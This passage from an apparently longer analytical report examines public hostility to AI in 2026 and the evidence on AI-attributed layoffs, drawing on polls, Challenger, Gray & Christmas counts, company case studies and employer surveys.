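### Hostility in the spring of 2026

Fear of losing jobs was only part of the public's hostility to AI. In an NBC News poll published on 10 March, 57 per cent of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. AI drew negative feelings from 46 per cent and positive ones from 26 per cent. Of the subjects in the poll, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular (Smith, 2026, *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*).

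Students were among the most visible critics. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, write that young people's scepticism had made headlines, and link to an Associated Press story about AI and booing at college graduations. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in June 2026. A majority of all adults were already more concerned than excited in 2023, three years before Huang and Altman spoke, and the share was 52 per cent both then and in 2026.

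Data centres gave people something local to oppose. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 65 per cent said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. On 2 May the Associated Press reported that unionised workers had allied with technology companies to counter local opposition. At the end of May, a YouGov poll found that 60 per cent opposed local data centres. Reassurance about jobs might not have reduced this opposition much, since 72 per cent of the opponents in the Quinnipiac poll gave electricity costs as a reason and 64 per cent gave water use. However, the poll did not offer job losses as a reason.

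Also in May, Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, about AI. YouGov tested some of its ideas without naming the pope, and 83 per cent agreed that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. In the same poll, 54 per cent agreed with a statement adapted from Altman, that AI will change jobs as new technologies have throughout history. YouGov did not name Altman either, so the result does not show that people trusted him. Those who agreed may still have expected job losses, because earlier technologies eliminated jobs too.

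### The charge of self-interest

AI companies need customers, sites for data centres and workable regulation, so public hostility can cost them a lot of money. Several journalists suspected this was why executives had begun to sound more cheerful. The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026), published on 11 June, dated the change to the previous month or so, as public opinion was turning against AI. It left open whether executives wanted to win people back or had come to understand AI's role at work better. According to Tech Brew, an economics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the newspaper that it was "simply bad business" to say a great new product would destroy the economy.

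The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* was blunter, arguing that "you do not sell a jobs apocalypse to retail investors". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had just predicted that AI would cause a labour shortage, and the article called his prediction a pitch. Bezos now runs Prometheus, a $41 billion AI company.

These investors were the future buyers of OpenAI and Anthropic shares. In May, Rogelberg wrote that both companies were reportedly preparing to list in 2026, each at an estimated valuation of $1 trillion. Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, with trading on the Nasdaq due to begin the next day, according to a second announcement by Anthropic (2026). The shares were worth $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion, before fees, was for the company and the rest for existing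 shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* (2026) ranked the sale among the largest of all time. OpenAI's listing is less certain because the reports in May gave no price and only the year.

Nvidia was already publicly traded, and its interest is easier to see. It sells the chips, so it gains whenever a business uses more AI or a town accepts a data centre. The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) reports that in July Huang himself suggested some companies' warnings about China might be attempts to shape regulation in their own favour. It also notes that Nvidia wants to keep selling to China.

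Respondents to a CBS News poll gave a range of reasons why AI companies promote AI, from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether.

### Replies to the charge

Altman defended his warnings in Sydney by saying that he had seen a real risk and thought it right to talk about it. Commonwealth Bank titled its account "We try to think out loud", a phrase from the same conversation. Someone who thinks out loud will sometimes be wrong in public, and it would be unfair to treat every correction as a sales tactic. But Altman's defence would be stronger if he had said beforehand how many jobs he expected to disappear and by when. Anyone could then check whether he had changed his mind because of the facts or because of his audience.

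According to The Wall Street Journal, Amodei wrote in a June essay that he had warned about job losses to give policymakers and companies the best chance of adapting, and had not been trying to be a "prophet of doom". He also wrote that "enduring job loss" was still possible.

That last remark is a problem for the commercial explanation. Anthropic was less than six months from selling shares to the public, so it had good reason to be reassuring, but its chief executive was still warning of permanent job losses. His co-founder Olah had done the same at the Vatican in May. A critic could reply that a reputation for candour helps Anthropic win customers, or that investors like to hear that a product can replace expensive staff. Both replies are plausible, but they make the commercial explanation very hard to refute, because both optimism and pessimism before a listing would count as salesmanship.

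The charge of a sudden change does not fit Huang at all, because he had held much the same view since 2023. Altman, too, had rejected Amodei's forecast a year before Sydney. Huang's consistency does not show that he is impartial, because Nvidia was already selling AI chips in 2023.

The Next Web also saw a commercial motive for the earlier alarm. Warnings of mass job loss made the technology seem very powerful, and they gave companies an excuse for layoffs that were really about spending. An employer who believes that AI can do the work of half the junior staff also has a reason to buy it.

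Since there is a motive for either message, motives cannot show which message is true. They can only affect how much weight a statement deserves. If Altman would have said that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely whether or not he believed it, his statement is no evidence about jobs, and a listener should be exactly as worried after hearing it as before. It would be a mistake to treat the statement as evidence for its opposite. Altman's admission of error deserves slightly more weight than the rest of what he said in Sydney, because he lost some credibility as a forecaster by making it, but it came with a message that investors and customers would be glad to hear.

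### Huang on career choice

Huang thought the warnings were harmful as well as wrong. In an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, in the week before 2 May, he said it would be "hurtful" if they persuaded young graduates not to become software engineers and the United States then needed "more software engineers than ever" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). He called it "ridiculous" to scare people by saying AI would eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He said such claims came from "people who are like me, CEOs", who adopt "a God complex" and soon think they know everything.

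He made confident claims of his own in the same interview, estimating that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years. He also accused the pessimists of assuming that demand for code was fixed at a billion lines a day, when "we need a trillion lines of code written" or more. Ma adds that data from the job site Indeed showed rising demand for software engineers.

In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 per cent in 2025 to 75 per cent in 2026. That fits Huang's explanation, but the figures do not show where this pessimism came from or whether it changed anyone's choice of degree.

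Even a fall in the number of computing students would not show that the warnings were to blame, because a weak job market would have the same effect. The Next Web described the market for new graduates as the worst in years. A student choosing a degree in early 2026 might well have known a recent computing graduate who could not find work, and that would have been reason enough to avoid the subject without any warning from a chief executive.

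Enrolment figures cannot separate these causes because they do not record students' reasons. Fear and a weak job market also reinforce each other. When graduates fail to find work, warnings about AI become more believable, and people who believe the warnings are more likely to see the weak market as permanent. A survey of students who considered computing but chose something else would help, especially if it asked what they had heard about AI and what they knew of recent graduates' prospects. Researchers could also compare regions where students had heard the same warnings but local employers were hiring at very different rates.

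If the warnings did put students off computing, whether that harmed them depends on the demand for software engineers when they would have graduated. Students who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030. If employers then want many more software engineers than they can find, Huang will have been right, and the students who stayed away will have missed well-paid work. If AI does most junior programming by then, the warnings will have saved many of them from training for jobs that no longer exist. Optimism can also do harm by encouraging students to train for such jobs, which is why Comyn wrote of a duty to avoid "false reassurance". Because Huang's argument about harm depends on his forecast of demand for engineers, it is not a separate reason to believe that forecast.

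## Layoff announcements that name AI as a cause

Most figures for AI layoffs in the United States come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help the people they lay off find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. When Huang criticised executives who blamed AI, the firm's count of AI cuts for 2026 stood at 49,135. By the end of November it had almost tripled, to 142,393.

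### How the firm counts job cuts

Researchers at the firm work from public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive. They count a job cut in the month a company announces it, even if the company will take years to carry it out. CME Group (2026) advises caution with the figures because they do not separate layoffs due soon from those due much later. Some of the people counted will take early retirement or another offer to leave, and some announced cuts never happen.

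Challenger, Gray & Christmas' tables list each job cut under only one reason. In the firm's *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), the cuts listed by reason add up to the month's total of 60,620. But employers often give several reasons at once. The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 and named AI among its reasons, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). If a plan like that is listed under one reason, either all of its job cuts are counted as caused by AI or none are.

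Challenger, Gray & Christmas chooses the heading for a job cut based on the employer's wording. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) for July counts Visa's 7 per cent reduction as AI. Visa had announced it as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which hospital leaders called misleading. Montefiore had not made clear what product it was using, so Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The AI total can therefore include cuts like Visa's, announced before AI has changed the work, and omit cuts like Montefiore's, where AI may already have replaced staff.

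### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, or 4.5 per cent of the 1,206,374 they announced. Only 75 of the AI cuts came in the first half of the year, according to HR Dive. Employers attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology in general in those six months, and the full-year total under "Technological Update" was 20,219. Employers therefore seem to have almost stopped using the vaguer label when they began to name AI.

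Andy Challenger, now the firm's chief revenue officer, suspected in mid-2025 that some of the cuts under the vaguer label were due to AI. A year later he said companies had gone "from hedging to aggressively citing it". A good part of the increase probably came from a change in what companies were willing to say, since AI did not become able to do 55,000 people's work between June and July 2025.

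The monthly figures for 2026 are just as uneven. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reported 21,490 job cuts attributed to AI in April. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May recorded 38,579, the most in any month since the firm began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. The total fell to 14,029 in June, according to the firm's report for that month, and kept falling until November. In the table, the figures for January–February and August–September come from subtracting the other months from the running totals.

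| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share | Source for AI cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% | Challenger, Gray & Christmas |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | Challenger, Gray & Christmas |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | CBS News |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | Challenger, Gray & Christmas |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | Challenger, Gray & Christmas |
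| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | Challenger, Gray & Christmas |
| August–September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% | Human Resources Director |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | Human Resources Director |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | Human Resources Director |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | Human Resources Director |

Huang gave his interview in May, the record month, but the firm did not publish the May figure until June. News reports at the time cited the January to April total of 49,135.

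These swings reflect when a few large companies made their announcements. They cannot reflect how fast AI was taking over work, because AI did not get worse between May and October. November's figure rose mainly because consumer-goods makers and insurers had begun to name AI as a cause. Until then, mostly technology companies had done so. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the most the firm has ever recorded for the industry (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

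AI's share of announced job cuts rose from under 5 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in the first 11 months of 2026, but employers announced 41 per cent fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) for November. Those cuts account for much of the drop, but excluding them, the total still fell by 21 per cent.

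Employers blamed AI for about 88,000 more job cuts than a year earlier but cut fewer jobs overall. Technology companies, which accounted for most of the cuts blamed on AI for most of the year, announced only about 25,000 more cuts than in 2025. These totals fit two explanations. Cuts for other reasons may have become rarer as AI cuts became more common, or companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

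All these numbers are small compared with ordinary job turnover. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to official data reported in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Carter's *Job Market* (2026) gives 1.567 million for October. Employers attributed an average of about 12,900 cuts a month to AI in 2026, or 0.8 per cent of September's total. May's record would be 2.4 per cent of that total.

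But AI's real share of layoffs could be higher than 0.8 per cent. The firm's total for all reasons averages 63,000 a month, about 4 per cent of the layoffs in the official data, because most employers lay people off without announcing it to the press. A dental practice that replaces its receptionist with a booking program, for example, would not be counted. The 21 per cent figure can't be applied to all layoffs either, because technology companies make up 26 per cent of announced cuts but a far smaller part of the workforce.

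### Four ways AI can lead to a layoff

An employer that names AI as a cause of layoffs may mean that AI now does the work, or that managers expect it to soon. The employer may also want to save on wages because it is spending so much on AI. Sometimes AI is only an excuse for layoffs made for other reasons.

A layoff announcement is AI washing in the full sense only when AI is an excuse for cuts made for other reasons. A company that lays people off to pay for AI data centres is telling the truth if it names AI as the cause, even though AI has not displaced those workers by taking over their jobs.

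The difference matters more for whether the jobs come back. They are unlikely to if AI is already doing the work, but managers who only expected it to may have to rehire if it can't. A company that cut jobs to fund a building programme could hire again when the programme ends, although by then AI may be able to do more of the work.

### What five companies said and did

Meta explained its layoffs mostly in terms of spending. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, told staff in April 2026 that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Meta laid off about 8,000 people on 20 May and decided not to fill 6,000 open roles.

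Meta planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year, up from $39.2 billion in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Meta to Slash 8,000 Jobs This Week Amid $145B AI Push*. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated that the layoffs would save about $3 billion (IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*). That is 2 to 2.4 per cent of the planned spending, so Meta could have built nearly all of its data centres without laying anyone off. It had also just reported record quarterly revenue of $56.31 billion, according to The Next Web's *Meta begins cutting 8,000 jobs this week*. Meta may have made the layoffs partly to show investors that it was controlling its costs.

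Expectations about AI also contributed to the layoffs. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said Meta was building towards a future in which AI agents would "primarily do the work" (Shibu). Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported that the company moved 7,000 employees to AI-related jobs two days before the layoffs. But its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that executives "don't really know what the optimal size of the company will be", which suggests that AI had probably not yet taken over the work of the 8,000 people laid off.

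On 19 May Standard Chartered said it would cut more than 15 per cent of its corporate function roles by 2030. The bank cited AI as a driver, according to Aaj TV's *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026), a Reuters story. "It's not cost-cutting; it's replacing, in some cases, lower-value human capital," said its chief executive, Bill Winters, according to the Miami Herald. The next day, after a backlash, he told staff in a memo that the press had taken his remarks "out of context" (Alliance News' *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"* (2026)).

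Winters's denial is hard to accept in full, because the bank raised its profit targets in the same announcement. It aimed for a return on tangible equity (roughly, annual profit as a share of shareholders' capital) of about 18 per cent from 2030, up from 11.9 per cent in 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore. A smaller wage bill would help it reach that target whether or not AI worked well.

The Miami Herald puts the cut at about 7,800 of 51,000 support roles. Spread evenly over four years, that is less than 4 per cent of those roles a year, so the bank could make much of the reduction by not replacing people who leave. It also intends to retrain some staff. Nobody can yet check whether AI is doing the work of the people who will go, because most of them still work there. Huang's remark that AI "has just arrived" does not count against the plan, because the bank intends to finish the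 cuts by 2030.

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, said on 15 April 2026 that it would lay off about 1,000 people, including 16 per cent of its full-time employees. The best evidence that AI was a cause concerns programming. Snap said publicly that AI was generating more than 65 per cent of its new code, according to Khaleej Times' *Snap to cut 1,000 jobs after activist pressure, bets on AI efficiency*. But writing code is only part of a programmer's work, and the layoffs affected the product and partnerships teams most.

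Snap had other reasons to cut jobs. It had never made a sustained profit, its shares had lost about 31 per cent of their value since January, and it had already cut a fifth of its workforce in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Two weeks before the announcement, Irenic Capital Management, an investment firm with about 2.5 per cent of one class of Snap's shares, had publicly urged it to use AI to eliminate around 1,000 roles. This background comes from The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). Snap's cut matched Irenic's figure, which would be an unlikely coincidence if Snap had chosen the number by measuring which tasks AI could take over.

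In the memo *Organizational Changes at Snap*, Snap's chief executive gives profitability and more than $500 million of annual savings as the purpose of the cuts (Spiegel, 2026). He then says AI lets the remaining teams "reduce repetitive work" and move faster. By his account, AI made the layoffs easier to bear but was not the reason for them. A reporter could honestly summarise the memo as announcing a layoff because of AI or a layoff to please investors.

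Amazon gave different explanations, within days, for the 14,000 corporate job cuts it announced in October 2025. It told staff in a memo that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that the company needed to be leaner. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, then told investors that the cuts weren't really driven by money or AI, at least for the moment. He blamed the company's culture, meaning the extra layers of management it had added during years of fast growth. This was consistent with his earlier warning that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, because that warning was about the coming years. A count of AI layoffs based only on the staff memo could have wrongly included all 14,000 jobs. Amazon confirmed another 16,000 corporate cuts in early 2026.

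Commonwealth Bank, which hosted Altman in Sydney, reversed job cuts that it had attributed to AI. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the calls that staff had to answer by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were in fact increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs, apologised and let the staff keep them.

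Commonwealth Bank's case involved only 45 jobs, but outsiders could check its claim because the bank had named the task, the program and the expected saving. The bank seems to have believed its own forecast of how many calls the bot would handle, rather than used AI as an excuse, and then found that it still needed people. Without a union and a tribunal to contest the decision, the 45 jobs would probably have been recorded as lost to AI.

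### Incentives to name AI

A company with falling sales, too many managers or an impatient investor can gain by talking about AI instead, because it can then present the layoff as a sign of progress. Naming AI in an announcement "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away", Andy Challenger said in the firm's report on July's cuts, and Winters had alienated employees within a day.

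The evidence from share prices is mixed. Snap's shares rose 8 or 9 per cent after it announced layoffs, but that day the company also forecast profit well above analysts' expectations, and investors may have liked the savings. Shares in Allbirds, a shoe company, rose about 600 per cent after it announced a move into AI, according to CBS News. That rise shows how much investors could reward any connection with AI, but it was not a response to a layoff.

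Employers have less reason to impress anyone in official notices. New York requires larger employers to notify the state before mass layoffs, and since March 2025 it has asked them whether technological innovation or automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices since then, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes.

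That is the best evidence of AI washing, because companies might be expected to give investors and the state the same explanation. But AI may still have played a part. Answering yes may invite questions from politicians, unions and a company's own staff, so lawyers would probably advise against it when the cause is debatable. Also, the form asks about automation, so a company that laid people off to pay for AI chips could truthfully answer no. Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words even more carefully as governments start to regulate AI layoffs, which would make the real number of such layoffs harder to find.

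Most analysts who have looked beyond the announcements think companies exaggerate AI's role. In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics said it suspected that some firms were presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was weak demand or earlier over-hiring. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, said her firm was not seeing AI replace workers in large numbers in the data. In February Altman had said much the same about AI washing, though he thought AI was displacing some workers.

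None of them put a number on the exaggeration, which would be hard to do from announcements alone. Confidential surveys of managers are a better source, because managers have less to gain from exaggerating in them. Others can test a company's claim if the company names the tasks AI has taken over and the people who used to do them. Of the five companies, only Commonwealth Bank did this, and its claim turned out to be wrong.

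### Huang's dates against the record

As Huang complained, companies did blame AI for layoffs before 2025, but rarely. They attributed 16,989 cuts to AI in 2023 and 2024 together, or 1.1 per cent of all cuts announced in those years. That number is the running total in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) minus the 2025 figure.

When Huang spoke, employers had attributed about 121,000 job cuts to AI since 2023. About 59 per cent of those cuts dated from before the end of November 2025, roughly when he thinks AI became useful, so his argument applied to more than half of them. By November 2026 the total had risen to 214,218, and his argument applied to only about a third, because two-thirds of the cuts had come after November 2025.

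His premise is also doubtful for the earlier cuts. In *Generative AI at Work*, first circulated in 2023, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. From late 2020 the company gradually gave its agents a program, built on an early OpenAI model, that read their chats with customers and suggested replies. Some agents got it months before others, so the economists could compare the two groups over the same period. Agents with the program resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. The gain was about 30 per cent for the least experienced or least skilled agents, and close to zero for the best.

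If the number of customer problems stays the same, 87 agents who are 15 per cent faster can do the work of 100. An employer could therefore have had a real reason to cut 13 jobs in every 100 several years before Huang's date of November 2025, without AI fully replacing any agent. The study did not find that the company made such cuts, but it does show that AI was "productive and useful" in at least one large occupation by then.

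In an experiment published in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave short professional writing tasks to 453 university-educated workers and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work higher. However, the tasks were self-contained and took less than an hour, and most jobs involve a lot of other work.

Huang's argument is stronger for software jobs, which many of the companies that blamed AI were cutting. The evaluation group METR ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. With AI tools they took 19 per cent longer, yet afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The result may not hold for beginners or unfamiliar code, and the tools have improved a lot since. But if programmers misjudged AI's effect on their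 own work so badly, managers could have laid people off in 2025 because of productivity gains that did not exist.

Such a layoff would be a mistake, but AI would still be part of its cause. Huang's dates can rule out only layoffs in which AI was already doing the work. A manager who cut staff in 2024 because they expected AI to be ready by 2026 would have been right, according to Huang's timetable.

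His dates are even less relevant to layoffs that pay for AI, because a company has to buy chips and build data centres before the programs that run on them are useful. The software company Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs in March 2026 partly to "self-fund further investment in AI", Shibu reports. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April, Andy Challenger said of technology companies that even where AI was not replacing the jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". Much of that money goes to Nvidia. TechRepublic lists Nvidia's processors first among Meta's purchases in the year Meta laid off 8,000 people.

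## What employers report in surveys and spending records

In large surveys by researchers, where executives have less reason to exaggerate, about nine in ten say AI has not changed the size of their workforce. Many more expect AI to change it within three years than say it already has, and most of those who expect a change predict cuts.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The US National Bureau of Economic Research circulated their paper, *Firm Data on AI*. Most respondents were chief executives or finance chiefs, and none were paid to take part. Central banks in three of the countries helped recruit them. Yotzov and colleagues asked how adopting AI had affected "the number of employees in your business over the past three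 years" (the wording in their slides). Respondents chose one of five answers, from a fall of more than 5 per cent to a rise of more than 5 per cent.

More than 90 per cent chose "no impact". To estimate an average, the economists treated every small change as 2.5 per cent and every large one as 7.5 per cent. By this estimate, AI had reduced employment by 0.09 per cent at the American firms and 0.14 per cent at the British ones, and raised it by 0.07 per cent in Germany and 0.32 per cent in Australia. The method is crude, since a firm that cut a third of its staff counts the same as one that cut 6 per cent. Executives may also overlook small effects. A firm of 250 people that used a chatbot instead of replacing three leavers has lost more than 1 per cent of its jobs, but its finance chief might well answer "no impact".

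The US Census Bureau, which surveys hundreds of thousands of businesses, has twice asked how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.6 per cent said AI had reduced it and 2.8 per cent said AI had increased it. Two years later, the shares were 2.0 and 2.3 per cent. Far more businesses were using AI by then, so if AI were cutting jobs wherever businesses adopted it, the share reporting a reduction should have grown.

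Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that 23 per cent of UK firms used AI, and that 4 per cent of those users told an official survey they had reduced staff. That is less than 1 per cent of all UK firms.

Every August, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks firms in its region what they have done because of AI in the past six months. Its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 4 per cent of service firms using AI had laid people off, up from 1 per cent in 2025. About 15 per cent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, 13 per cent had hired more, and over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturer reported layoffs. The share of service firms reporting layoffs was 10 per cent in 2024, when AI was much less capable. It varies so much that it probably depends on a handful of firms, so the rise since 2025 may not be the start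 of a trend.

### What executives expect

In the four-country survey, 26 per cent of executives expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next three years and 63 per cent expected no effect. On average, executives expected a fall of 0.7 per cent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a fall of 1.2 per cent and British executives expected 1.4 per cent. The British forecast had been 0.8 per cent in early 2025.

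Researchers asked some of the British firms that expected cuts how they would make them. About two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, so layoff announcements would miss most of these losses.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 financial executives, conducted near the end of 2025 by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives said AI had almost no effect on employment in 2025. Their forecasts covered only 2026 and implied about 502,000 fewer American jobs, or just under 0.4 per cent of the total, with a margin of error from about 262,000 to 741,000. Firms with at least 500 employees expected to shrink because of AI, while smaller ones expected to grow slightly. Half of all respondents said AI would not replace any roles, and 44 per cent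 described at least some replacement.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported effect so far | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, winter 2025–26 | Over 90% none in three years | 26% fewer jobs, about 11% more, within three years |
| Census Bureau, in Tabarrok | US businesses, winter 2025–26 | 2.0% fewer jobs, 2.3% more, in six months | None given |
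| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US financial executives, end of 2025 | About zero in 2025 | Just under 0.4% fewer jobs in 2026 |
| New York Fed | Service firms using AI, August 2026 | 4% laid off staff, 15% hired less, 13% hired more, in six months | None given |
| Bank Underground | UK firms using AI | 4% made reductions | None given |

It is less clear how far to trust the forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues show that their American and British respondents usually predict their own firms' employment well a year ahead. But predictions about AI have been less accurate in New York. The New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) found that 13 per cent of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI within six months. About the same share had expected this in 2024, but only 1 per cent reported such layoffs in the 2025 survey. That survey asked about the previous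 six months, so it could have missed some layoffs made soon after the 2024 forecast, though probably not enough to explain the gap.

Even accurate forecasts by existing firms would not add up to a forecast for the economy. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* that such surveys leave out firms that do not exist yet and the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. They therefore think their estimates are too pessimistic about jobs. In March 2026 their American respondents expected AI to reduce hiring over the next 12 months by 0.8 per cent for workers with degrees and 1.1 per cent for those without. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 employees that normally hires 200 people a year would hire about two fewer.

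### Cuts made in advance

Some employers cut staff or stop hiring because of what they think AI will soon be able to do. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) bases this conclusion on a January survey of executives. A report by the same two authors found that 90 per cent of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected productivity gains from AI, according to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

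This figure is hard to reconcile with the central banks' finding that 90 per cent reported no effect. The wording explains some of the difference. An executive who froze hiring because AI might be useful next year could truthfully say that *adopting* AI had not changed the number of employees. A freeze also takes time to affect headcount, and it may cover only one department. But if nine in ten firms across the economy had held back hiring for this reason, more than 15 per cent of AI-using service firms in New York should have reported hiring less.

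Results are generally more dramatic in surveys of large companies. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 80 per cent reported workforce reductions. Many had made cuts irrespective of AI adoption (Angelo 2026), so the 80 per cent figure is not a count of AI layoffs. Gartner found no correlation between cutting staff and earning a higher return, which is a problem for companies that expected AI to let them do the same work with fewer people.

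The consultancy Mercer found that 99 per cent of chief executives expected AI and automation to cause "at least some" headcount reduction within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. The figure shows how common this expectation is but gives almost no indication of how many jobs would be lost, because the head of a company with 50,000 employees could agree while expecting to lose a single team.

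### The Ramp and Revelio Labs study

Surveys rely on executives' judgement of what AI has done to their firms, whereas payment records show which firms bought AI, when, and how much they spent. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links records from Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and bills, to staffing data that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. The study, dated 30 June 2026, covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

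A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. About three-quarters of the firms never did. The heavy adopters were the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months. They averaged $33.67 per employee a month, compared with $2.78 for the light adopters.

Over the first 24 months after adoption, the heavy adopters' headcount was on average 10.2 per cent higher than the comparison group's, and their entry-level headcount was 12 per cent higher. Light adopters showed no detectable change in total headcount. The result supports Altman's claim to CNBC a few weeks earlier that the companies adopting AI most were also hiring most.

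Firms that buy AI tend to be growing already. The median heavy adopter grew by 8.9 per cent in the year before adoption, while the median firm that never adopted grew by 1.6 per cent in the year to December 2024. If the economists had compared these two groups, they would have credited AI with growth that was already under way. They instead compared each heavy adopter with firms that would become heavy adopters later. For example, they could compare a firm that adopted AI in January 2024 with one that adopted it in January 2025, using only the months before the second firm started.

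This removes permanent differences between firms, but firms also choose when to buy AI. Suppose a start-up raises money from investors in January 2024 and spends it on ten new employees and a set of coding tools. A similar start-up raises its money a year later. The first will outgrow the second during 2024 even if the tools have no effect on hiring. This is a realistic worry because venture capital funds had backed 34 per cent of the adopters, compared with 9.5 per cent of the other firms.

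The sums involved make it more plausible that something other than AI drove the hiring. The average heavy adopter had about 27 employees and spent $33.67 per employee a month on AI, or roughly $11,000 a year. Growth of 10.2 per cent means almost three extra employees, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. New funding or a rush of orders would explain both the AI spending and the extra salaries more simply, although software can be worth far more than it costs. The estimated gain also keeps growing, to about 57 per cent by the 24th month, although few firms contribute to the last figure.

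The economists tested whether the two groups had been growing in parallel before adoption. They found significant differences in heavy adopters' total headcount in three of the 11 months they checked, so the comparison is imperfect. When they split the sample by industry, only the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms, had a statistically significant gain.

The study also measures only the firms in its sample. If an AI-heavy start-up wins customers from an older company that then lays people off, the study may count the start-up's new jobs but miss the older company's losses. The sample excludes a firm in any month when it has fewer than five employees or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp, so some failing firms drop out. Kharazian and colleagues admit they do not know how AI would produce the growth, but still tell readers to "be skeptical" when chief executives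 blame AI for layoffs. Their evidence shows that heavy spending on AI and growing employment often go together, but it cannot show that a particular company's layoffs had another cause.

### The opposite result in Denmark

By contrast, economists at Denmark's central bank found weaker employment at firms that adopted AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, and tracked their staffing through monthly wage records. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11 per cent lower, relative to its earlier trend, than at non-adopters.

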